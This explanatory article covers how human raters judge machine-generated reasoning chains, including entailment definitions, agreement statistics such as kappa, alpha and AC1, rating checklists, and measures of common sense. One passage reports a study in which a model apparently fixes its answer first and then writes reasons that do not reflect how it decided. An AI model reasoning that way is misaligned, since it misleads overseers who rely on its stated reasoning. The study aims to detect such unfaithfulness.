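# How people judge whether machine-generated reasoning chains are correct

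## What does it mean for a person to validate a reasoning chain?

A reasoning chain is a sequence of statements that a machine produces to support an answer. Question-answering programs produce these chains, as do the large language models behind today's chatbots, which often write out their working before stating a conclusion. A person validates a chain by reading it and judging whether it is correct. This person, called a rater or an annotator, may be a paid crowd worker, a trained staff member, a subject expert or an ordinary user. Researchers use the judgments to train and test other programs, and sometimes as evidence that a system's explanations deserve trust.

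A short example comes from eQASC, a dataset that Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, built from science questions. The question is what can cause a forest fire, the answer is static electricity, and the chain runs:

- Static electricity can cause sparks.
- Sparks can start a forest fire.
- So static electricity can cause a forest fire.

Each line is a step, which can introduce a fact, draw an inference from earlier steps, or do both. The first two lines introduce facts and serve as premises, the statements the argument starts from. The last line is the conclusion, which only joins the question and the answer into one sentence.

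Crowd workers saw the question, the correct answer and two facts, and had to say whether the facts together made a reasonable chain of reasoning for the answer. They could also mark that one fact was enough by itself, that the facts didn't combine, that a further fact was missing, that the question or answer made no sense, or that the case was borderline. The instructions told workers to think of what they would say to a friend or write in an exam, and let them look things up on the web. Because the form gave the answer, workers did not have to work out for themselves, for example, what causes forest fires.

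### Why the standard is a reasonable reader

Jhamtani and Clark call a chain valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and they say premises entail a conclusion "if a person would reasonably conclude" it from them. Logicians use a stricter definition, under which premises entail a conclusion only if it cannot be false while they are true. The forest-fire chain fails the stricter test because its premises could be true and its conclusion false, for example if the sparks that static electricity causes are all too weak to light a forest. Most readers will accept the chain anyway, because they know about lightning and dry grass.

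The logical form of a chain doesn't determine whether people accept it. Raters accepted "cells contain nuclei, and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei" but rejected "smog contains ozone, and particulates are in smog, so particulates are in ozone". Both chains have the same pattern, and neither is a proof. The difference is what raters know about cells and smog. They may have accepted the first chain because they already knew its conclusion was true.

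The human standard predates this dataset and comes from research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set it out in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, and very probable inferences counted as true. For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. Annotators marked the hypothesis that he died in 1993 as true, even though he might have survived until 1994. Raters could also use common knowledge. Guidelines in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) give the examples that a company has a CEO and that a country's president is one of its citizens.

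Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, found counterexamples to each definition they considered from formal logic. Strict implication, the logician's test above, accepts some entailments it should reject. A contradiction strictly implies everything, so "Oswego is and is not the capital of New York" would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Any set of axioms would likewise entail every theorem that follows from it, including ones no reader could work out. The test also rejects some entailments it should accept. "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "there are Algerians in France", because Paris could in principle come to belong to another country.

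Korman and colleagues prefer the human definition, but they change it from what a typical reader *would* infer to what the reader would be *justified* in inferring. If most people fall for a certain fallacy, a step in a chain that commits it counts as an entailment under the usual wording but not under the amended one. Jhamtani and Clark's word "reasonably" is closer to the amended version, but a dataset of verdicts can only record what raters concluded, and someone still has to argue that they were justified.

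Korman and colleagues point out that entailment in this sense, unlike logical entailment, is also nonmonotonic and nontransitive. Nonmonotonic means that an extra premise can undo a good inference. If the cardinal's story also said that he died in hospital in January, the conclusion about 1993 would no longer follow. Nontransitive means that a series of acceptable steps may not add up to an acceptable whole, so a rater can approve every step of a long chain without thereby approving the chain. One way this can happen is through accumulated uncertainty. If each of seven steps has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all seven hold is about 48%.

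### Right answer, good support, true record

A rater who ticks "yes" on a reasoning chain might mean that the answer is right, that the chain supports the answer, or that the chain shows how the model reached it. One of these can be true when another is false.

Jhamtani and Clark give an example of a reasoning chain that reaches a correct answer without supporting it. The question is what eats krill and plankton, and the answer is sponges. The chain's premises are that whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and that sponges contain microscopic animals. It concludes that sponges eat krill and plankton. Sponges do eat them, but the facts about whales don't show this. A valid chain for the same answer uses the fact that sponges are filter feeders. A chain can also fail in the opposite way, when valid steps lead from a false premise to a wrong answer. For example, "whales are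 fish" and "fish breathe through gills" together imply that whales breathe through gills. A rater who checks only how the steps fit together will accept that chain, but a rater who also checks the facts will reject it.

Whether the chain shows how the model reached its answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, reasoning that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern. The answer is right, and the reason supports it. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model wrongly answered no again, reasoning that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different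 continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

A rater who saw only the hemisphere chain would correctly accept it. Nothing in its text shows that the model leans towards "no" regardless of the order of the places. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret such pairs as a sign that the model settles on an answer early and then builds reasons for it. They acknowledge that a change of wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, though their probing experiments found traces of the bias inside the model before the chain began. Under either explanation, they needed a second question and hundreds of runs to see the problem, which a person reading one chain doesn't have.

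In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning chain a later one depends on. They used chains that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for grade-school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence changed its meaning, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each time choosing which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best of them scored 48%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

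In one test item, about a runner, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". This sentence depended on filler about breaking the problem down step by step, while the earlier sentence that gave the distance had no measurable influence. However, the distance was also in the problem itself, so the model could still find it after the earlier sentence was deleted. The method will therefore tend to miss the influence of any sentence that repeats a fact given elsewhere. Readers' accuracy also differed between the models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, below guessing, for Qwen-3. Even so, readers mostly could not tell which sentence a step depended on, although they were educated, the maths was easy and every question came with a hint.

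By reading a chain, a rater can judge whether it supports the answer and, if they know the subject or can look it up, whether the answer is right. They cannot tell whether the chain is faithful, since neither correctness nor faithfulness guarantees the other.

### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers usually have no answer key for checking raters' verdicts, so they have several raters judge the same items independently and count how often they agree. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains that agreement is necessary for correctness but doesn't guarantee it. If a second group of raters would give different verdicts, the first group's verdicts aren't trustworthy as a whole. But even if both groups would give the same verdicts, everyone may share a mistake.

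The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. In Artstein's example, annotators search for rare phrases about renamed genes, which make up about 200 of some 19,000 words. If two annotators each marked 200 words with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

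Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Such coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses each rater's own acceptance rate. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters and pools all their verdicts into a single rate.

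Suppose two raters judge 100 steps and agree on 90. If each accepts 90 steps, they would both accept a given step by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Expected chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each accepts 50 steps instead, expected chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The table also gives two other coefficients for the same verdicts.

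| | Each rater accepts 90 | Each rater accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The rejections explain the drop in kappa. In the left-hand column, 15 steps are rejected by at least one rater, but only 5 by both. In the right-hand column, 55 are rejected by at least one rater and 45 by both. Raw agreement is the same in both columns, but the right-hand column gives much better evidence of whether these two people can recognise a bad step.

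*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts with none missing, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, apart from a small correction for sample size. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and can treat a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.74 if all mismatches count the same and 0.85 if the labels are treated as numbers, so an alpha means little unless the researchers state how they weighted disagreements.

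Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of acceptances. This term is at most 0.5 and shrinks as one verdict comes to dominate, while kappa's chance term grows. AC1 therefore stays high in the left-hand column. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) treats the low kappa in such cases as a paradox and stresses the advantages of AC1.

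AC1 is an imperfect remedy because, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*, it can be positive even when raters judge independently of each other. If two raters each accept 90% of steps at random, without reading them, they will agree on about 82% of steps, with a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.78.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents both sides of a long-standing dispute over which coefficient is right. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from the raters' real verdicts, as if they were all guesses. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the items are nearly all alike. The reply seems stronger for reasoning chains. If 95% of steps are sound, a rater is useful for finding the other 5%, and a low kappa correctly indicates that the data contain little evidence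 of whether the rater can find them.

Verbal labels for these scores also need some care. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, as given in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that these boundaries are arbitrary. According to Artstein, computational linguists tend to want 0.8 before they call an annotation reliable. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose a main coefficient before they see the results, and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it.

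In one real case, Arcuschin and colleagues checked their data by having two annotators mark 400 of the comparison questions as clear or ambiguous. The annotators judged only the questions, not reasoning chains. Both called 390 questions clear and 3 ambiguous, and they disagreed on the other 7. Raw agreement is 98.3%, Cohen's kappa is 0.453 and AC1 is 0.982. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lopsided labels and take AC1 as confirmation of near-perfect agreement. The data are sufficient for their purpose, which was to show that ambiguous questions are rare, since both annotators found very few. But two people who assigned these labels at random, at the same rates, would have scored an AC1 of about 0.97. The annotators agreed on three of the ten questions that at least one of them thought ambiguous.

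## What do raters check when they judge a chain?

How often raters agree depends partly on what they have to decide. If a form has only one box, for "reasonable", each rater must decide alone whether the facts are true, whether they bear on the answer, whether anything is missing, and how big a gap is too big. Two raters may disagree only on the last point and still give opposite verdicts, and someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell why. Researchers have therefore split the question into parts.

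### From one question to several

Jhamtani and Clark asked their crowd workers a single question about each chain and offered several kinds of "no" as answers, mainly to make the workers think. Three workers judged each chain, and on 84% of chains at least two of them chose the same one of the six options. When all three chose different options, Jhamtani and Clark labelled the chain invalid, the same label they gave a chain that all three rejected.

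Later rating forms separated truth from logic. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) had crowd workers mark whether each fact was generally true, then decide whether the conclusion would follow if all the facts were true. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) is a dataset built on the same separation, so an inference in it can count as valid even if a premise is false. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) had raters judge each step's relevance and logic separately, and mark whether the step introduced new information.

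This separation leaves the logical question as vague as before. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that sensible people will sometimes disagree about what is a reasonable inference, as with "If Plutonium is not fissile and Plutonium is radioactive then plutonium is dangerous". One rater may accept it because radioactive things are usually dangerous, and another may reject it because neither premise mentions danger. For the crowdsourced part of their dataset, Clark and colleagues kept the inferences on which workers agreed most. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the disputed cases that raters would need a better question to settle.

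### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

Philosophers had already worked on this problem. In the 1970s Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair wanted a way to assess the arguments people meet in newspapers and debates, few of which are deductively valid. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, a review of Blair's collected papers, describes how they began by sorting fallacies into irrelevant reasons, problematic premises and hasty conclusions. A good argument avoids all three, so its premises must be relevant, acceptable and sufficient. Johnson and Blair published this test in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, and it became a standard part of informal logic, the study of reasoning in everyday language.

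According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a premise is acceptable if it is true or otherwise acceptable, for example as a reasonable assumption under uncertainty. It is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. The premises are sufficient if they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion as true, likely or plausible.

It is difficult to say how much support is enough. Thirty years after the textbook, Blair (2007), in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, argued that the three criteria still had a place, though in "much-modified roles". He had come to see sufficiency as a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. Hitchcock gives the example of the courts, where a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt but a civil claim needs only a balance of probabilities, so the same case can be strong enough to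 win damages but not to send someone to prison. If Blair is right, two raters with different standards of sufficiency may both be reasonable, and a researcher who wants them to agree has to choose a standard for them.

An argument's premises can establish its conclusion even when one of them is irrelevant. Hitchcock gives an example from the ancient Stoics: if it is day, it is light; it is day; grain is on sale in the market; so it is light. The grain has nothing to do with the conclusion. Hitchcock suggests asking whether the inference would still hold without the premise. A similar test is central to the most detailed set of instructions for raters.

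### How RDTE scores a chain

*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) turned the three criteria into rating scales. Its dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), has about 1,000 short chains, each with a conclusion and two or three premises that GPT-4 or ChatGPT proposed to support it. Some chains concern multiple-choice science questions, and others concern questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Some conclusions are wrong answers, because raters should also be able to catch plausible arguments for false claims.

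Raters score each premise from 1 to 5 on three scales. Factuality substitutes for acceptability, and raters score it only for the science chains because the others rely on facts few people know, such as an actor's year of birth. On the relevance scale, an off-topic premise gets 1, and a premise whose removal would barely weaken the support gets 3. The third scale, redundancy, is an addition to Johnson and Blair's test. A premise is redundant if the other premises support the conclusion just as well without it. A restatement gets 1, and entirely new information gets 5.

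Weir and colleagues added redundancy to the criteria because they wanted the ratings for a program that searches for a proof of each premise. A repeated premise makes the program use part of its search budget twice, but a human reader loses only a few seconds.

Raters then use a checklist to give the whole chain a sufficiency score from 1 to 5. Many of the checklist's conditions limit the score. The premise and sufficiency checklists together contain more than 30 conditions, and the table lists some of those for science questions.

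| What the rater finds | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise merely restates the conclusion | At most 2 |
| Any logical error | At most 2 |
| At least two of these: a redundant fact, an untrue fact, an irrelevant fact, missing information | At most 2 |
| A fact with a score of 1 or 2 for factuality or relevance | At most 3 |
| A gap that a 10-year-old would not fill | At most 3 |
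| A gap that a 10-year-old would fill | At most 4 |
| Two premises are enough and a third is redundant | 4 |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as acceptance.

One example is a question about which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The conclusion is that erosion best explains it, which is the right answer, and the premises are:

- Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
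- Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
- The Grand Canyon is a landscape.

All three premises are true, so each gets 5 for factuality. None repeats another, so each also gets 5 for redundancy. The premises about widening and erosion get 5 for relevance, but "The Grand Canyon is a landscape" gets only 3, because the argument is hardly weaker without it.

The sufficiency score is 2. The premises establish that erosion can change landscapes and that this landscape has changed, but not that erosion made the canyon wider. Folding, one of the wrong options, can change a landscape too, so the premises would support that answer equally well if "folding" replaced "erosion". A rater who already knows how the canyon formed could easily miss this gap.

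The explanation for the score of 2 is a little inconsistent. It describes the facts as relevant and nonredundant, but then gives a redundant premise and missing information as the reasons for the score. The score doesn't depend on those reasons, because another condition caps it at 2 when the conclusion assumes an effect that the premises don't directly link to its cause. When a question asks which option is "best" and the premises ignore the other options, raters disregard the word "best", which works in the chain's favour.

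Only 27% of chains passed, meaning they scored 4 or 5. Raters found at least one irrelevant premise (rated 3 or below) in 49% of chains and at least one redundant premise in 36%. Among the chains with factuality ratings, 28% had a false premise. These chains are raw proposals that the program would normally filter, and some support wrong answers, so the 27% doesn't measure how often raters would accept finished explanations.

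The factuality scale matters most for wrong answers. No chain for a wrong science answer passed, but some chains for wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions did, because raters of those chains judged only whether the premises, if true, would support the conclusion.

### Did the criteria make raters more consistent?

Two raters scored each chain independently. Weir and colleagues compared the raters' agreement before any discussion with agreement in the *Entailer* data and in the larger set of GPT-3 inferences from which Clark and colleagues later selected the clearest cases.

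| | RDTE | Entailer | GPT-3 inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Four of the paper's authors | Crowd workers | Crowd workers |
| Raw agreement | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The improvement is large, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the criteria. The RDTE raters wrote the paper themselves. They had annotated examples together and written the conditions as they went, so they shared a good deal of understanding that they never wrote down. They were also experts with a stake in the work, while the earlier raters were crowd workers. One of the RDTE raters rated every chain, so each pair of ratings includes that person's, and the alpha of 0.53 measures how closely three colleagues agreed with that rater.

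The chains differed as well. Weir and colleagues deliberately kept the hard cases that come up during a search, which probably lowered their agreement and makes the improvement more impressive. But the raw figures may not be comparable. If every mismatch counts equally, we can calculate the chance agreement behind each pair of figures. For RDTE it is about 55%, which fits two labels with roughly a third of chains accepted. For the GPT-3 inferences it is about 43%, and two labels can't produce less than 50%. Those workers probably had extra options, like the "it depends" and "unsure" boxes on the *Entailer* form, which give people more ways to disagree.

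Weir and colleagues also make the earlier instructions sound vaguer than they were. They write that workers simply had to say whether the reasoning "goes wrong", but the *Entailer* workers judged each fact and the inference separately. Those workers did lack a rule for how much an argument may leave out. Weir and colleagues' comparison changes the raters, the chains and the form all at once. A fair test of the criteria would give the same chains to two groups of new raters, one using the checklist and the other using the old form.

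Even under these favourable conditions, alpha was 0.53, well below the 0.8 that computational linguists tend to want. Weir and colleagues blame most of the disagreements on human error, such as a rater overlooking a condition or a flaw. That is plausible with a checklist this long, but the raters themselves classed the disagreements as errors.

Authors can agree much more closely when the checks are simpler. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers checked 800 chains about moral judgments against their own four yes-or-no criteria: no missing step, no contradiction, no invented detail and a coherent order. They agreed on 96.6% of chains, with a kappa of 0.87. However, their aim was to get clean chains, so they had a model rewrite any that failed.

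Agreement can also be high when raters don't have to decide whether the reasoning is right, which is harder than recognising that a passage contains an inference. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), raters saw a question and a model's text, but not its final answer, and chose one of five labels, such as off-topic, paraphrase or explicit reasoning. Alpha was 0.873 for these labels and 0.919 for a five-point relevance score.

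### Why sound steps do not make a sound chain

An RDTE chain has only one inference. In a longer chain, small doubts can add up, but a chain can also fail when none of its steps is in doubt.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Given the relevant passages, the model wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. Every step is right, but the model then answered *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*.

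To find such cases, Chu and colleagues had raters make four main judgments:

- Step soundness: does the evidence, or an earlier step, support everything in this step? One unsupported claim makes the whole step unsound.
- Alignment: does the chain pursue what the question asks for, with the right entity, relation and type of answer?
- Closure: if the chain's claims are true, do they establish the answer that the model gave?
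- Completeness: if the chain's claims are true, do they establish the correct answer?

The film chain meets the criteria for soundness, alignment and completeness, and fails only on closure. Chu and colleagues call a chain locally sound if all its substantive steps are sound, and globally sufficient if it has both alignment and closure. Headings, plans and restatements of the question don't count as substantive steps. In informal logic, global sufficiency instead concerns whether an arguer has dealt with objections and rival views.

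Chu and colleagues had raters first judge the steps and the alignment without seeing the model's answer or the correct answer. Raters saw the model's answer before judging closure, and the correct answer only at the end. This order prevents a rater from forgiving a weak step because the chain reaches the correct answer. Jhamtani and Clark's workers could do that, since their form showed the correct answer. Chu and colleagues' raters also didn't know which model had written a chain, and none saw more than one model's response to the same question.

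The chains came from three open models, two versions of Qwen3 and one of Ministral 3, which answered questions from three public collections. Two screeners cut the questions from 1,300 to 866 by removing any that were ambiguous, couldn't be answered from the supplied passages, or had a faulty reference answer. With one response from each model per question, this left 2,598 responses. Two of six raters judged each response independently, and a seventh settled disagreements. The table shows the raters' agreement before the seventh stepped in.

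| Judgment | What the rater could see | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a step is substantive | Question, evidence, chain | 99.9% | 0.989 |
| Step soundness | Question, evidence, chain | 95.1% | 0.726 |
| Alignment | Question, evidence, chain | 97.1% | 0.739 |
| Closure | The above and the model's answer | 97.7% | 0.797 |
| Completeness | The above and the correct answer | 95.0% | 0.759 |
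| Whether the answer is correct | The above and the correct answer | 99.7% | 0.990 |

Raters agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right, but much less on whether the reasoning was. Alpha was lowest for step soundness, though the difference from alignment is small enough to be chance. About 90% of steps were sound, which inflates raw agreement. When one rater called a step unsound, the other agreed about 75% of the time.

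Raters disagree more often about whole chains than about individual steps, because a single disputed step can change the verdict on the chain. They agreed on 95.1% of individual steps, but on only 89.9% of responses when judging whether every step was sound. The seventh rater had to review 823 responses, nearly a third of the total. Raters had disagreed about step soundness in 595 of them and about whether the answer was correct in 8.

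After this review, 2,059 responses were locally sound, but 145 of them (7.0%) failed as a whole. In 69 of these, the chain established the correct answer but the model gave a different one, as in the film example. In another 51, the chain was directed at the wrong target, and in the remaining 25 it ended before reaching an answer.

These failures, though only seven per cent, matter more to a rater who wants to catch wrong answers, because 132 of the models' 484 wrong answers (27.3%) followed a chain with no unsound step. A rater who checked only the steps would have approved all of those chains. The opposite mismatch was more common. In 371 responses, the chain addressed the question and established the model's answer but contained at least one unsound step. A rater who checked only the overall argument would have approved those.

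The exact rates are specific to carefully screened questions and to these models, which were fairly small and answered without an extended thinking mode. Chu and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, apply the same guidelines. It classified 3.9% to 11.0% of the smaller Qwen model's responses, depending on the question collection, as locally sound but failing as a whole. For the larger Qwen model, the range was 0.4% to 5.9%. Better models may make this mistake less often, but a rater still has to compare the chain with the question and the answer to notice it.

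### How criteria change the standard

Separate criteria show where raters disagree, which a single verdict can't do. They also let researchers correct one kind of mistake without revisiting the other judgments. But researchers differ on which faults belong under which criterion.

Careful raters in all three projects would notice the same error in the earlier chain, which starts from "whales are fish" and concludes that whales breathe through gills, but they would record it differently. On the *Entailer* form, a rater would mark the first fact false and the reasoning good. Under the RDTE rules, the chain gets 3 for sufficiency and fails, because one false fact is enough to fail an otherwise perfect argument. Under Chu and colleagues' rules, it passes closure, since raters take its claims as given, but fails step soundness unless the evidence describes whales as fish.

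Criteria also limit how generously raters may read a chain. Everyday arguments leave things out, and informal logicians often apply a principle of charity when they fill the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as choosing the interpretation that makes the argument most credible, often by adding the weakest premise that would connect it to its conclusion. RDTE raters may fill a gap with little penalty only where a 10-year-old would fill it. Chu and colleagues' raters may draw inferences that a chain's claims directly imply, but when they judge closure they may not supply a missing fact, even if it appears in the evidence they are given.

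Such limits make sense because a rater who fills every gap is partly judging their own argument, which in the Grand Canyon example would hide a real fault. But some of the RDTE conditions penalize things that wouldn't mislead a reader. For example, a premise containing "therefore" lowers the score to 1, however good the argument is. Raters can apply that rule very consistently, but their agreement would not be evidence that the chain is wrong.

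The checklist can also be harsh when faults combine. A chain can still score 4 if it has one redundant premise, or if it omits something a 10-year-old would supply. On a literal reading, a chain with both faults can score no more than 2, because it has both a redundant fact and missing information. A lenient reader would skip the redundant premise, fill the gap without noticing it and accept the chain. Weir and colleagues measured agreement only among people who helped to write the checklist, so their figures don't show how many readers would do the same.

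## What makes a step plausible as common sense, and to whom?

Weir and colleagues let raters forgive a gap only if a 10-year-old would fill it, so the raters needed some idea of what a 10-year-old knows. Many rating tasks rely on common sense in this way, and some don't define it. The CLUE user study, for example, asked people whether reasoning chains were correct from a commonsense standpoint. A rater could take that phrase to mean that a step is usually true, that everybody knows it, or only that it isn't absurd. Researchers have tried to be more precise by asking how often a statement is true, or whether other people would agree with it.

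### How often is it true?

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had the language model GPT-3 write roughly 6.5 million short inferences about everyday life. Each inference, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape", links an event to a cause, a result or an obstacle, and is about the size of one step in a reasoning chain. Paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how often each inference in a sample holds true. They chose from five options, which the researchers merged into three verdicts.

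| Option | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Always/often | Always true, or quite often | Accepted |
| Sometimes/likely | Sometimes true, true for some people, or likely | Accepted |
| Farfetched/never | False, farfetched or unlikely | Rejected |
| Invalid | Makes no sense | Rejected |
| Too unfamiliar to judge | The rater doesn't know enough about one or both phrases | No judgment |

The main problem is the "sometimes/likely" option, because something can be true for some people without being likely. One inference on the form was that PersonX fails to go home and, as a result, is grounded, which happens to some teenagers but very few adults. A rater could reasonably choose "sometimes/likely", and the inference would then count as accepted, just like one that is nearly always true. The same rater could also accept that PersonX fails to go home and, as a result, has a wonderful night.

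This leniency suits the collection of possible events that West and colleagues were building. It works less well for a reasoning chain, because if an answer depends on PersonX being grounded, that step has to be likely in the case at hand, and an "accepted" verdict doesn't show that it is.

Merging the options also changes what counts as agreement. Two raters who choose "always/often" and "sometimes/likely" count as agreeing after the merger, while two who choose "sometimes/likely" and "farfetched/never" count as disagreeing, although both pairs are one option apart. The rejected group also mixes false statements with nonsense.

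Three workers judged each of 4,000 inferences, 3,000 from GPT-3 and 1,000 that people had written for an earlier collection. Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. West and colleagues also report 90.5% agreement, but this is probably not pairwise agreement. Majorities accepted about 81% of the inferences, so two workers would agree by chance about 69% of the time, and a pairwise agreement of 90.5% would give a kappa of about 0.7 rather than 0.41.

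The figures fit much better if 90.5% is how often a worker's verdict matched the majority of the three. In that case, any two workers agreed about 81% of the time, and the three split two to one on more than a quarter of the inferences. These workers had qualified by rating similar statements accurately, so a random group of people might have split more often.

### Is it common knowledge?

A statement can be true without being common sense, because most people may not know it. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) contrasts common sense with referenced knowledge, which includes encyclopedic and expert facts. According to the paper, the most useful sign of common sense is whether people can learn something from their own experience, and another is whether it is only a mutual belief.

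Annotators applied this distinction to 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a widely used multiple-choice test for AI systems, and judged that about 22% did not depend on common sense. That figure includes questions that called for basic knowledge, a borderline category. Only about 5% of all the questions clearly called for encyclopedic or expert knowledge. Even so, people who write and use a test of common sense can evidently disagree about what belongs in it.

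Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, avoided having to draw this line themselves. They treated a claim as common sense if people agree about it and also know that they agree. Their 2,046 participants, nearly all in the United States, rated claims from a set of 4,407. Some were plain facts, such as "A ball is round", and others were aphorisms or political claims from news stories and campaign emails. Each participant rated 50 random claims, which gave about 23 ratings per claim, and answered two questions about each:

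- Do you agree with this statement?
- Do you think most other people would agree with it?

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, a follow-up that uses the same ratings, give the score for a claim as:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict the majority's view

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

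Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. For example, 19 of 22 people (86%) agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", so consensus is 2 × (19/22 − 0.5), or about 0.73. Awareness is 0.95 because 21 of the 22 (95%) expected most others to agree. The score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or about 0.83. The table adds four invented claims.

| Claim | Agree | Expect most others to agree | Consensus | Awareness | Score |
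|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience is imperative to run a country | 86% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Shared and known to be shared | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Shared, but few people realise it | 95% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Disputed | 55% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Rejected by nearly everyone | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The last invented claim scores as high as the one that nearly everyone accepts. A high score means that people agree about a claim and know that they agree, but they may agree that it is false. To use the score for a step in a reasoning chain, a researcher would also have to check which way the majority voted, and the majority could still be wrong.

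It is also hard for raters to judge what other people think. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how people understand words for animals and politicians, compared the share of people who gave the same answer with the share participants expected to agree with them. Participants expected about two thirds of others to agree, across most of the range of actual agreement. Most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. If raters do the same with common sense, their answers about other people partly reflect their own opinions.

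CSSLab, the research group Watts founded, reports better predictions for some subjects. Its paper *How “Common” is Common Sense?* finds that people's expectations about technical statements are almost perfectly accurate on average. That average could be accurate even if people in the minority still misjudge everyone else.

### How much common sense do people share?

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agree on every claim in some set, to find out how much common sense a whole population shares. If large groups agreed on large sets of claims, common sense would be widely shared. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, the lab's own summary of the work, reports that most of these groups contain few people or cover few claims. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Whiting suggested that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

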